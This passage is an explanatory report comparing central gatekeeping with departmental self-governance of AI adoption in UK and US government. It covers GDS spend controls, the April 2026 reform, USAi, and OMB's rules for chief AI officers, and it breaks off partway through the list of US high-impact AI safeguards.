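# Central gatekeeping or departmental experimentation: how governments approve their own use of AI

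## What is being centralised when a government controls its departments' AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a lot of their ordinary work. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives examples in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026): flagging suspicious benefit claims, matching travellers' faces to their passports, copying details from application forms, summarising meetings and translating obsolete computer code. A department that wants a system like this needs approval, and governments differ over who should give it.

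The centre of government means the bodies that coordinate or control departments, such as the Treasury and Cabinet Office in the UK or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the United States. Under central gatekeeping, a department may not use or buy an AI system until a central team agrees. Under decentralised experimentation, departments decide for themselves which AI systems to try, keep or drop. Supporters of a central gate expect a specialist team to catch dangers that a department would miss. Opponents expect the gate to be a bottleneck, where the team's limited capacity sets the pace for every department, and a single point of failure, where one failure is enough to stop or harm the whole system.

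"Central control" of AI can mean a rulebook, a list of systems, a panel that can refuse funding or an order to turn a product off, so two people who agree that the centre should control AI may want quite different things. The arrangements are also changing while people argue about them. On 1 April 2026 the UK government stopped requiring departments to get central approval for digital spending above set thresholds. In August it put a director general, Ollie Ilott, in charge of an AI Taskforce in a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

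### One system from idea to daily use

Suppose a UK department receives thousands of letters a day from people whose payments have gone wrong, and a team there wants software to read the letters and put the urgent ones first. This imaginary example follows the rules in force since April 2026.

The team decides whether to propose a project. The main official guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), advises it to start from users' needs and to choose AI only where it beats existing techniques. If the project will cost more than £5 million over its whole life, the team must enter it on a central list, called the pipeline, under the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026). The Treasury and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets digital standards for departments, can see the list, but entries don't need their agreement.

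Next the team writes a business case to explain why the project is worth the money. Approval means formal permission to spend, buy or deploy, and in most cases the department's own investment board now gives it. The Treasury must approve any spending above the department's delegated authority limit, the sum below which the department may spend without asking. It must also approve any proposal it considers "novel", "contentious" or "repercussive" (meaning that it could set an expensive precedent for the rest of the public sector). In these cases the decision formally belongs to a minister, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. Inside the department, the accounting officer, a senior official, answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money.

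The department's commercial staff run the purchase, often through an agreement that a central buying body, the Crown Commercial Service, has already negotiated with suppliers.

The sequence also includes two kinds of examination that officials can easily confuse. Assurance assesses a project's risks and prospects to inform a decision, but does not itself give permission. Safety review examines whether an AI system could cause serious harm in a given use, and whether the safeguards suffice. The department's own assurers do most of the assurance, with help from GDS on complex or risky projects, and they must do it before any procurement begins. The *Digital Assurance Playbook* gives them thirteen headings to check, including duplication, ageing technology and accessibility for disabled people. One heading covers AI principles and another covers the publication of a transparency record. An assurer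 could be satisfied that the letter-sorting project will arrive on time and within budget, and still have little idea how often it puts a desperate person's letter at the bottom of the pile. That question falls mainly to an AI governance board, a group of senior leaders and experts that the AI Playbook tells each organisation to set up to review and authorise uses of AI.

The department then pilots the tool, perhaps on one office's post. At this stage it must publish a record of the tool under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). If the pilot goes well, senior managers in the department decide to launch. A tool can also go live without that decision, and the National Audit Office warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. After launch, the same department monitors the tool for a gradual loss of accuracy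 as the letters change, and should keep a fallback in case it has to turn the tool off. GDS tracks performance figures for whole departments rather than checking this tool.

A US agency follows much the same sequence with different officials. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes the current OMB rules for high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help build the system must examine it, and someone must sign to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for promoting AI use and managing its risks, can grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision to use a system without one or more of the required safeguards. The agency tells OMB about the waiver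 but does not need its approval.

In both countries, departments give nearly all approvals themselves. UK departments are now writing their own procedures to replace the old central approvals. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) has issued an assurance policy for this purpose, and its digital team has settled on three gateways: an early one that requires an overarching brief from teams, a second that goes into more depth, and a third that runs continuously.

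### Three ways in

That sequence suits a tool that a department commissions or buys for one job. AI also reaches departments by two other routes that skip most of the steps.

A general assistant is a program that drafts, summarises and answers questions on almost anything, while an agent also carries out tasks by operating other software. A single purchase of either covers a whole workforce, and staff then find new uses for it without writing proposals or business cases. For example, a caseworker might paste forty letters into the assistant and ask which to answer first. The caseworker is then using it to sort letters without approval, and probably without anyone senior knowing.

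Departments also acquire AI when somebody switches on a feature in software they already own. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now include AI tools by default, and the National Audit Office notes that other mainstream products run AI in the background without users always noticing. The AI Playbook lists "bolt-on AI elements (paid or free)" among the things a department might buy. A government procurement note, *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, gives the example of a body buying a video-conferencing suite. Its buyers are thinking about the number of users and the quality of the calls, but the suite can also include AI. A workshop report that WiredGov carried in May 2026 described suppliers activating AI within products already under contract, "sometimes without buyer knowledge" and often with no contract clause to govern it.

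The routes differ in when the last formal decision takes place. For a purpose-built tool, it comes at launch, when the department knows what the system does and has pilot results. For an assistant, it comes at purchase, before anyone knows how staff will use it. For a switched-on feature, it may have come years earlier, when the department signed a contract before the feature existed.

### The powers inside "central control"

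A central government body can hold at least eight separate powers over departments' AI: writing rules, keeping a register, giving advice, reviewing safety, vetoing spending, running shared platforms, buying on behalf of all departments, and ordering a system to be stopped. It can hold one of these powers without holding the others.

Rules apply in advance to a whole class of cases, and each department judges for itself whether it complies. OMB's memoranda and the UK playbooks work like this. Advice concerns a particular case, and the department can reject it. This is roughly what GDS gives today on projects below the delegated authority limit, and the *Digital Assurance Playbook* calls it support and challenge. An AI register lists the AI systems a government uses, and may or may not come with the power to stop them.

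People confuse safety review and the spending veto more often than any other pair. A spend control requires central approval for spending above a threshold, and the UK operated one for digital projects through GDS until 2026. An official with that power can refuse a project for being poor value without asking whether it is dangerous. A central safety team could conclude that a system will hurt people and still have no power to stop its use. Anyone who proposes "central review" should be asked which they mean, because a spending veto needs accountants and safety review needs people who can test models.

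Central buying changes the terms on which departments can get a product. Under its OneGov programme, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs shared services for federal agencies, negotiates prices that any agency can choose to use. A deal with OpenAI that GSA announced in 2026 offers a 50% discount for 27 months from 1 October. Another gives agencies 40% off usage of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

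An order to stop applies to AI systems already in use, so it leaves departments free to launch new ones. A government could let every department launch what it liked and keep a strong central power to shut down systems that went wrong, which would give it a great deal of central control without requiring central approval before launch.

### What counts as central gatekeeping

The definition has three parts. The control must cover a department's use or purchase of an AI system. Approval must come from a party outside the department. The department must be unable to proceed until it has that approval.

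The third part provides a simple test: what happens if the central team never replies? Under gatekeeping the department waits, while under the other powers it carries on, perhaps at higher cost or with less help. Arguments about delay therefore focus on gatekeeping, because work stops until permission arrives, whereas late advice is only a nuisance.

Standard-setting is not central gatekeeping, because a department can read a standard, judge that it complies and start the same day. Joint purchasing is not gatekeeping either, as long as the department may still buy elsewhere. Regulating private firms is a different activity, because a government needs legal authority to restrain a company, and the company can go to court. A government restrains its own departments as their employer and customer, and can often do so by memorandum.

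An American case from 2026 shows where that line is. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safeguards on military and surveillance uses, President Trump banned the company's technology across the federal government, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she also held the defence department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government could therefore decline to buy from Anthropic, but it could not use its buying power to punish a critic.

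### Cases that strain the definition

The UK's transparency register is easy to classify on paper because it carries no veto. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A department has to submit a record only once a tool has reached the pilot stage, when it is already running, and the tool can keep running even if GDS never looks at the record. The duty to publish does not guarantee that departments will do so. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the work at GDS, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

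But a register can act as a gate if another approval depends on it. In February 2025, the government made publishing a record a condition of complying with its digital spend controls (PublicTechnology, 2025). A department without a record could then, in principle, be refused permission to spend. That veto ended with the spend controls in April 2026, although the register itself had changed little. Checking that the records exist was left to assurers inside departments.

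Official advice that nobody dares ignore is harder to classify. *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* (2025) contains eleven policy reforms that departments should follow on a "comply or explain" basis, which means that a department may depart from them if it gives its reasons, so there is no formal gate. But if an accounting officer goes against written central advice on an AI system and the system then harms people, Parliament will ask why, and having explained the decision at the time is a weak defence on its own. An official who expects this may refuse to sign anything until GDS has said something encouraging, and the department then waits just as it would if GDS had a veto.

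It seems better to keep the definition strict and call this advice, partly because the remedies differ. A government can abolish a veto by changing a rule, but it can only weaken this kind of deference by supporting officials who depart from advice for good reasons. Counting how often departments explain instead of complying would do much to settle whether the deference exists.

Some staff may use only one AI assistant on their laptops, and it is centrally supplied. In UK central government, Microsoft's Copilot is the main approved AI tool, and a small number of departments have approved ChatGPT Enterprise under strict criteria. The National Audit Office adds that individual departments remain responsible for their own security and assurance decisions. Blocking every other assistant is central gatekeeping by the definition above if the centre forbids them, but departmental gatekeeping if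 a department's own technology chief does. The central version is an odd form of gatekeeping because it controls which product staff may open but not what they do with it, so it would not stop the caseworker with forty letters.

### USAi: supply as a gate

A government can influence which AI its departments use without banning any, by offering a platform that is much easier to use than the alternatives. GSA launched one, USAi, in August 2025. A GSA release described it as a "sandbox" where agencies could test, experiment with and deploy models from leading providers at no cost. USAi offers a chat assistant, a console that shows how staff are using it, and a connection that lets an agency's own software call the models. At the launch, a GSA official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts", deciding which models appeared.

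No rule obliges an agency to use USAi, but agencies have a reason to choose it because it saves them work. An agency that buys a model independently has to run the procurement and then grant an "authority to operate", the formal security clearance for a federal computer system, which can take months. Models in the USAi catalogue are ready now. Ryan Palmer of GSA, in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), described GSA as handling "most of the boring work" so that agency teams can "just rapidly turn the key". Buying outside the catalogue is an inconvenience for a large agency with its own security and procurement staff, but a small agency may have no realistic alternative to USAi, so the platform can be close to a gate for it. Langevin's example of a stretched agency is the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which was still working out its procedures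 for high-impact AI when it published its compliance plan.

Price also affects how strongly agencies are drawn to a central platform. Will (2026) reported in September, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, that USAi now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage. A free service is hard for agencies to refuse, but a fee gives them some reason to compare alternatives.

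A central purchasing body can also withdraw AI models it has made available to departments. On 27 February 2026, the day of the president's directive against Anthropic, GSA removed the company's models from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts with more than $52.5 billion in sales in the 2025 financial year. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed some of the users: a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management, a national laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees, and a NASA laboratory that had just used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. A court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA restored the models.

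The government used two powers that day. The president's directive ordered agencies to stop using the product, however they had obtained it. GSA's removal cut off one source of supply, and by itself would have left agencies free to buy the product by another route. Neither followed from a safety review of how agencies were using the models. A platform owner can shut out a supplier for reasons unrelated to the risk of a given use, and every agency that relied on the platform loses access at the same time.

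Central supply can also weaken departments' own checks on AI tools. In GovCIO's coverage of the launch, one person complained that agencies' chief information officers were "really dragging their feet" over authorising ChatGPT and Copilot, and thought it would be good if USAi could bypass them and reach employees directly. Some of the officers responsible for these approvals may have been slow for no good reason, but others may have had concerns about their own agency's data that GSA was in no position to judge.

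### Risk does not follow price

A spending threshold plainly counts as central gatekeeping for anything above it. The trouble begins when a risky AI feature costs nothing extra.

The letter-sorting system could reach a department by any of the three routes. As a purpose-built tool, it might cost £6 million over its life, enough to put it on the central pipeline. Through an assistant the department already pays for, it would add little or nothing to the bill, and as a free update to the case-management software, it would add nothing. In all three cases, the harm is that someone in serious trouble waits weeks for a reply because software ranked their letter low. A control based on price would cover only the purpose-built tool.

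The price of an AI system can also change when its risk does not. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any eligible agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1. By late 2026 agencies were paying for usage at a discount. An agency that used Claude to sort letters under both deals would have paid much more under the second, though the risk to the people writing in was the same.

Risk also depends on how a department uses the software. The transparency policy gives the example of a tool that turns images of handwriting into text. A department that uses it to digitise an archive does not normally need a record. If the department uses the same tool on paper application forms, it may need one, even if the licence costs the same, because a tool that reads some people's handwriting badly could affect whether their applications succeed.

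The UK rules already treat price as the wrong trigger in one case. The pipeline threshold is £5 million for digital projects in general but £0 for cryptographic products, which keep information secret, so the centre expects to be told about every one of those, whatever its price. AI has no £0 threshold. It can fall under the "novel" test, but the official page *Getting approval to spend money on a service* (2026) gives AI as an example of novelty only where the department has no internal expertise. Because this measures inexperience rather than danger, a department with a capable AI team could put a system in charge of something dangerous without the project counting as novel. The test also applies to proposals to spend money, and a free feature gives the Treasury no spending to approve.

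A price threshold is a poor way to control AI because so much AI now comes inside other products, at a price that reflects the supplier's sales strategy. There is still a good case for using one to find big, slow, costly failures. Expensive projects tend to be large and harder to abandon, and the National Audit Office is surely right that scale and complexity add to risk. Spending is also easy to see, since a department's finance staff will almost certainly notice a £20 million contract.

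An alternative is to base control on how AI is used. The US category of high-impact AI is defined by a decision's effect on people, without reference to cost. But somebody has to notice the use and report it. A department may not know that a supplier has turned a feature on, or that its caseworkers have started asking the assistant which letters matter.

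## A central veto over spending: the UK Government Digital Service, 2010 to 2026

For more than a decade, until April 2026, GDS ran spend controls that regulated UK departments' technology according to its cost. Although the controls weren't designed for AI, they are Britain's longest trial of central gatekeeping over technology. They left behind savings figures, audits and a continuing argument about how much power the centre should have.

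### Where the power came from

The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to cut the deficit. Its Cabinet Office minister, Francis Maude, made departments ask for approval before they spent large sums on consultants, advertising, property or IT. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which the Cabinet Office set up in 2011, handled the requests for digital spending.

GDS needed no special law for this. Parliament votes money to departments and expects the Treasury to control how they use it. *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter from HM Treasury to accounting officers, restates this principle. The Treasury delegated part of this authority to the Cabinet Office, so GDS ran the digital control "on behalf of HM Treasury", according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. A department that ignored the control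 would have been spending without authority, and its accounting officer would have had to explain that to Parliament. But the Treasury could end GDS's power just by changing its own letters and guidance.

### From case-by-case permission to pipelines

Under Maude's controls, a department needed specific prior approval for digital spending above £100,000 and for other technology spending above £5 million, according to Civil Service World. It had to ask before the "discovery" phase, when a team researches what its users need before building anything. Government Transformation's *Review of cross-cutting functions and spend controls published* lists four "red lines" that the government also set for IT contracts. No contract could cost more than £100 million over its lifetime, no department could extend an existing contract, and no hosting contract could last more than two years. A company acting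 as systems integrator, making all the parts of a system work together, could not also be a service provider to the same body.

In 2018 the Cabinet Office moved to a lighter system that GDS had been trying out with a few departments. Each department listed its planned digital and technology spending for the next 15 months in a pipeline, and set up an assurance board that included someone from GDS. If a project met GDS's published criteria, the board marked it "assured" and the department could start spending. A project that fell short of some standards but wasn't contentious was labelled "monitor", and the department had to agree a plan with the centre to fix the shortfalls. Projects that were novel, contentious or unlikely to meet the standards were labelled "control" and still went to the Cabinet Office minister.

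After 2018, the veto applied mainly to cases that a department's own board had labelled as awkward. The GDS member could object to a label, but the centre no longer assumed that it should see everything above the threshold.

In 2024, the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6* partly tightened the rules. It kept the £100,000 threshold for public-facing services but set a £1 million threshold for all other digital, data and technology spending. The technology threshold had been £5 million. An online form rated each case high, medium or low for risk and importance. GDS had a say in high-rated cases and most medium ones, though departments that had earned autonomy could handle medium cases without it. Low-rated cases needed nothing further from GDS in any department. A minister decided the most contentious cases.

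A department running a large project needed approval at the main business cases, before inviting bids, before signing a contract and at the start of each phase of development. The last approval point came before the service was fully live, and GDS was not scheduled to review the system again unless the department wanted more money for it. This is a serious gap if the concern is an AI tool that gets worse with use.

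GDS and departmental assurers judged whether a proposal was good value, whether it followed the government's technology code and digital strategy, and whether it duplicated something another team already had. Public-facing services also had to meet the Service Standard, the government's rules for building services that people can use. These are sensible checks, and most concern whether a project will work and what it will cost.

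### How much money the controls saved

The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that GDS estimated the controls had cut IT spending by £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016. The ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament breaks most of this down by year: £365 million in 2012–13 (including savings from redesigning services), £91 million in 2013–14, £391 million in 2014–15 and £339 million in 2015–16. Government Digital Service's *Spend controls* (2019) gives about £353 million for 2018–19.

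GDS arrived at the £91 million figure after correcting errors in its calculations. Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reported that the National Audit Office (NAO) found GDS had in many cases not followed the official method for calculating that year's savings. For one contract, GDS had at first left out the cost of customised software support for the option it chose. Some of the evidence was more than a year old, and in other cases the NAO could not tell whether a saving came from cancelling an activity or continuing it. Computer Weekly could not find out the original figure, even from the NAO, which had also found inconsistencies in the previous year's figures. According to the ministerial answer, the government's internal auditors checked all four yearly totals, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic.

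Even when the arithmetic is correct, savings are hard to measure because they are a comparison with spending that never happened. Suppose a department asks for £10 million, GDS objects and the department spends £7 million. GDS can count £3 million as saved, although the department might have trimmed the project anyway, or might have asked for £10 million because it expected a cut. The count can also be too low, because nobody records a saving when a department drops a bad idea that it knows GDS will refuse. A full account would also subtract the staff time that departments spent getting approval. The controls probably saved a lot of money, but the £1.3 billion figure is best read as a rough estimate by the organisation that was taking credit for the savings.

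In the 2017 audit, applications below £1 million accounted for only 1% of the estimated savings, or roughly £13 million over five years. That detail matters more for AI than the total. There was little financial reason to make departments seek approval for small contracts, though GDS could still defend a low threshold for public-facing services on quality grounds, since a cheap website can waste many people's time.

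The same figure gives some support to the 2026 decision to release small cases from central approval. It does not cover cases between £1 million and a department's delegated authority limit, which the government released at the same time and which may have produced a good share of the savings.

### GOV.UK Verify: a central product without enough customers

GDS also built products for departments to use, and by 2017 it planned to spend 57% of its budget over the next four years on developing shared platforms. One of its main products was GOV.UK Verify, which let people prove their identity online when they used a government service. The argument for it was that one good system ought to be cheaper than a separate one for each department, and that people would have to prove their identity only once.

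Departments were slow to adopt Verify. GDS wanted 25 million users by 2020, but Verify had about one million in early 2017, according to ITPro's *Spending watchdog questions GDS's digital transformation credentials*. The same article reports that nine departments were supposed to start using it by the end of 2016 and none did. Twelve services were using Verify by then, but GDS let nine of them offer another way to sign in, which the National Audit Office thought undermined the business case and confused users. Some people found Verify difficult to use, and departments found it harder to adopt than they had expected.

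HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had its own tool that did much the same job. The auditors estimated that this overlap would reduce Verify's savings by £78 million. Low use also meant that the centre would have to fund Verify for longer, and it gave the private companies that checked people's identities less reason to cut their prices.

GDS had a veto over digital spending throughout this period, partly to avoid duplication, yet two identity systems existed side by side. A central team can use a spending veto to refuse money for a rival product, but the veto can't make the team's own product work for a department's users. Refusing is also awkward when the service involved collects the country's taxes. GDS also had an interest in the outcome, because it would have been ruling on a competitor to its own product.

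Verify failed to spread, but departments do not always reject central platforms. GOV.UK, the single government website that GDS also built, replaced many separate sites, and the auditors considered the evidence for its savings strong. By September 2026, GDS had a team for One Login, a newer sign-in product, and the chart in DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) no longer lists Verify.

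### What the controls did about AI

The version 6 guidance does not mention AI. One of its four aims for GDS's assurance is to help "novel, complex and high-risk activities succeed", where "high-risk" refers to the risk that a project fails rather than the risk that a system harms people.

Under these rules, if someone considered an AI project novel or contentious, the assurers could rate it "control" and ask more questions. But the published criteria did not require them to test how the system behaved. Routine purchases were likely to get even less attention. According to the guidance, most low-rated cases were repeat or "commoditised" spending that kept existing work going. A renewal of office software fits that description, and by 2025 such a renewal could include an AI assistant.

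The only explicit link between the controls and AI was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), whose records GDS publishes in a repository on GOV.UK. The standard is compulsory for all government departments, and for their arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) if they deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public. This requirement is set by policy rather than law, so the government tied it to the spend controls.

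Ian Murray, then a minister in the science department, explained to an MP on 24 February 2026 how this worked, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Before a team received a budget for a tool covered by the standard, it had to commit to publishing a record. This condition was fairly weak, because a team could get the money and then publish late or never. But it was the only point at which a department could face any consequence for failing to be open about an algorithm, and it ended with the controls five weeks after Murray's answer.

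Nobody had asked GDS to deliver AI safety, so the controls did not fail at it. They also do not show whether a central safety team would succeed. The £1.3 billion is evidence about expensive contracts, so it is not a reason to centralise AI approvals as a safeguard against harmful systems.

### The reform of April 2026

The reform came from the Office for Value for Money, a body set up to look for waste, whose report on controls appeared alongside the 2025 budget. The *Digital Assurance Playbook* sets out its five principles:

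- The people closest to delivery should take decisions.
- The centre should oversee the biggest strategic risks and the priorities that cut across departments.
- Departments and their arm's-length bodies should have their own experts.
- Approval should normally happen once, and the people accountable for the decision should give it.
- Relations between departments and the centre should rest on trust, openness and collaboration.

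These principles fit together well enough for most digital projects. They are harder to apply to AI, where small local decisions can add up to a large shared risk. If thirty departments each use the same model for a minor task, each use looks like a decision for the people closest to it, but their combined dependence on the model looks like a risk for the centre to manage. The principles include no rule for telling when many small decisions amount to a big one.

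The Treasury also raised most departments' delegated authority limits, so more spending now goes ahead without its consent. In return, it told accounting officers to expect it to take a greater part in their internal committees and to scrutinise their processes and management information more closely. Each department is to agree a memorandum of understanding with the Treasury, and departments must report more predictably to Parliament. The centre will therefore know less about individual decisions but more about how departments make them.

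This could work well in a department with strong assurers. GDS's playbook says that some organisations are mature enough to trust their teams with independent decisions, while others still need firm approval points. GDS expects departments' procedures to become more varied. It leaves each department to work out which kind of organisation it is, though a department that is bad at assurance may also misjudge this.

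Central control ended on 1 April, but GDS gave departments about three months to rethink their own procedures and did not expect these to be final when the change took effect. It also warned that delivery teams might wrongly assume that the end of spend controls removed the need for their own department's assurance. The scrutiny given to an AI project starting that spring probably depended a great deal on which department it was in.

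The pipeline is the main safeguard against the centre losing sight of a department. Each department's chief digital and information officer answers to the Treasury for keeping the pipeline up to date. The centre can use it to spot large projects that need help, and listing a project above the delegated limit alerts central assurers. But entries contain only basic information, and the £5 million threshold leaves out most small AI tools.

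### Maude and his critics

Maude thought the centre had already become too weak before any of this happened. In his 2021 report for the Cabinet Office, *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*, he called for the central functions (the teams for specialisms such as IT and buying that work across government) to have a stronger mandate and more authority to hold departments to account. He found value for money "often poor". He also complained about permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments and usually serve as their accounting officers, and Civil Service World based its headline on that complaint, *‘Perm secs are remarkably immune from accountability for spending’*.

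He proposed rebuilding GDS as a smaller, more capable digital centre and rigorously enforcing the four red lines through the spend controls. He also proposed that permanent secretaries explain their department's basic technology to their peers and a minister. This last idea has merit, because officials who have to explain a system to others have a reason to find out how it works.

Maude returned to the subject in a review of civil service governance published in 2023. He thought the central functions had been weakened and fragmented, according to Civil Service World's *Maude*, and he wanted an official of permanent secretary rank to lead each major one. WiredGov's *Maude Review* notes that one of his examples of fragmentation was the government's decision to split digital work between GDS and a second central body, the Central Digital and Data Office.

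The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called Maude's diagnosis strong in its *IfG response to the Maude review on civil service reform*. Its programme director Alex Thomas, in *Francis Maude’s review of Whitehall should lead to cross-party agreement*, thought that many of the recommendations made sense, though not all. Emmett (2024), in *The Maude report*, was more doubtful, arguing that Maude had mostly offered institutional fixes for political problems and that reform needs strong support from ministers. The government shelved the 2023 review as soon as it was published, which rather supports Emmett's argument.

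Emmett's argument also suggests that the early controls may have been strong because Maude, a senior minister who cared about IT contracts, was willing to argue with his colleagues about them. A later minister with the same formal powers but less interest might have achieved much less. If so, a government that applied the same rules to AI would not necessarily get the same results.

Maude and the Treasury disagree most sharply over accounting officers, whom the 2026 reform relies on to maintain standards once the central veto has gone. If Maude is right that permanent secretaries rarely suffer for bad spending, the government has handed responsibility to people who have little to fear from using it badly. The Treasury argues that responsibility was blurred while the centre kept approving spending, and that departments can answer properly for decisions that are clearly theirs. That is plausible,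 but eight months is too short to test it, because large IT projects usually take years to go wrong.

The evidence from GDS supports Maude's case most strongly on large contracts, where the centre had experience that departments lacked and where nearly all the savings came from. Verify's slow spread suggests that his case is weaker for shared products. His case for a central veto on AI would need a further argument, because neither of his reviews rests on evidence about preventing harm from AI systems.

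### Where responsibility lies in December 2026

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had brought together GDS, AI policy and the AI Security Institute. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute. Lord Vallance chairs the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, which is responsible for driving the overall strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

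The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced AI systems. He also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The government therefore has people at the centre who can examine a powerful model. But these experts now work in the Cabinet Office, the experts in assuring digital projects work in the culture department, and the Treasury has what remains of the power to refuse money. A government that wanted a central gate for AI would have to bring these abilities back together.

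The job titles are also hard to follow. The Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption across the civil service, but the culture department's interim chart for September lists the Government Chief AI Officer under GDS, next to digital strategy and assurance. This may only mean the move was unfinished.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She pointed out that the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains GDS or its AI incubator. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up its adoption, because GDS had struggled to change departments from inside the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), published the following week, argued that separating AI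 policy from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder. Supporters of the change can reply that the Cabinet Office has more influence over other departments than the science department ever had. GDS's history suggests that such influence helps the centre a lot in stopping things but less in changing how departments work.

### No complete list of the AI in use

None of these bodies appears to have a full list of the AI that departments use. In his February answer, Murray told the MP there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". He said that work under the government's AI action plan was improving information about that use. Earlier that month, another MP had asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems or planned to. In his reply, which is in Parallel Parliament's other *Government Departments* (2026) record,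 Murray described the ATRS repository and said that departments were adding records regularly, but he gave no number.

The repository is useful but incomplete, because the standard's scope is too narrow. The standard would not normally cover an assistant that staff use to draft internal papers, or most of the models running inside other software. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a particular model, the centre could not use the repository to find every department that relied on that model.

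The consequences became visible in the autumn, when the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked individual departments whether they were using open-weight models from Chinese developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The Department for Work and Pensions replied on 26 November that it used none, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer on 2 December, saying that it did not make such models available to staff "on our cloud platforms", according to UK Parliament's *China* (2026).

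The Foreign Office's wording would still be true if a supplier had built a Chinese model into a product, or if a team had installed one on its own machine, though nothing suggests that either has happened. The Department for Work and Pensions answered with an unqualified no, which is more useful, but it can only be as sure of that answer as it is of what its suppliers run.

The old spend controls would not have helped Spencer much, because an open-weight model is usually free to download and a department could start using one without making a purchase that GDS would review.

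## A duty on each agency to govern its own AI: US chief AI officers

US federal agencies publish an annual list of their AI uses and mark those that could seriously affect people. The lists are part of an approach that is almost the reverse of GDS's old spend controls. OMB writes the rules, and each agency reviews its own systems, takes responsibility for the risk and reports what it has done. An agency can proceed even if OMB never replies, so this is not central gatekeeping. The approach works only if agencies apply demanding rules to projects they want.

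### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023, and in March 2024 OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) turned it into specific duties. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO) and about six months to publish a compliance plan. Uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety had to meet minimum safeguards by 1 December 2024. Agencies that couldn't meet that deadline had until 15 October to ask for an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

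President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but OMB kept most of the governance structure. Its replacement memo of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, still requires CAIOs, compliance plans, inventories and safeguards. OMB merged the rights and safety categories into a single category, high-impact AI. Langevin's comparison of the two memos shows that OMB also dropped a duty to give the public plain-language notice of these systems, along with some rights to opt out. The tone changed more than the structure. Agencies must now "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and treat governance as a way to enable innovation.

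### What each agency must do

M-25-21 covers every executive agency, including the independent regulators, but not national security systems. The CAIO can be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has "significant expertise in AI". The 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must choose someone of senior executive rank and convene an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs the board and the CAIO is vice-chair. Other members include the people responsible for security, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights.

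The heavier duties apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to government services. OMB presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the CAIO, who can reverse the decision at any time.

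If a US benefits agency wanted the letter-sorting tool, its team could argue that the software only determines which letter a caseworker opens first, and that a human still makes every decision about money. Human oversight does not take a system out of the category, but the team could fairly say that the ranking is not a principal basis for anything, although a person whose letter waits for weeks might disagree.

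If the agency did accept the label, it would have to meet seven safeguards:

- Test the system before use, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's model may send it queries and study the answers.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the dates for reassessment.
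- Monitor the system for harm and declining performance, with periodic human review "where feasible".
- Train the staff who operate it to interpret and act on its output.
- Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe "when practicable".
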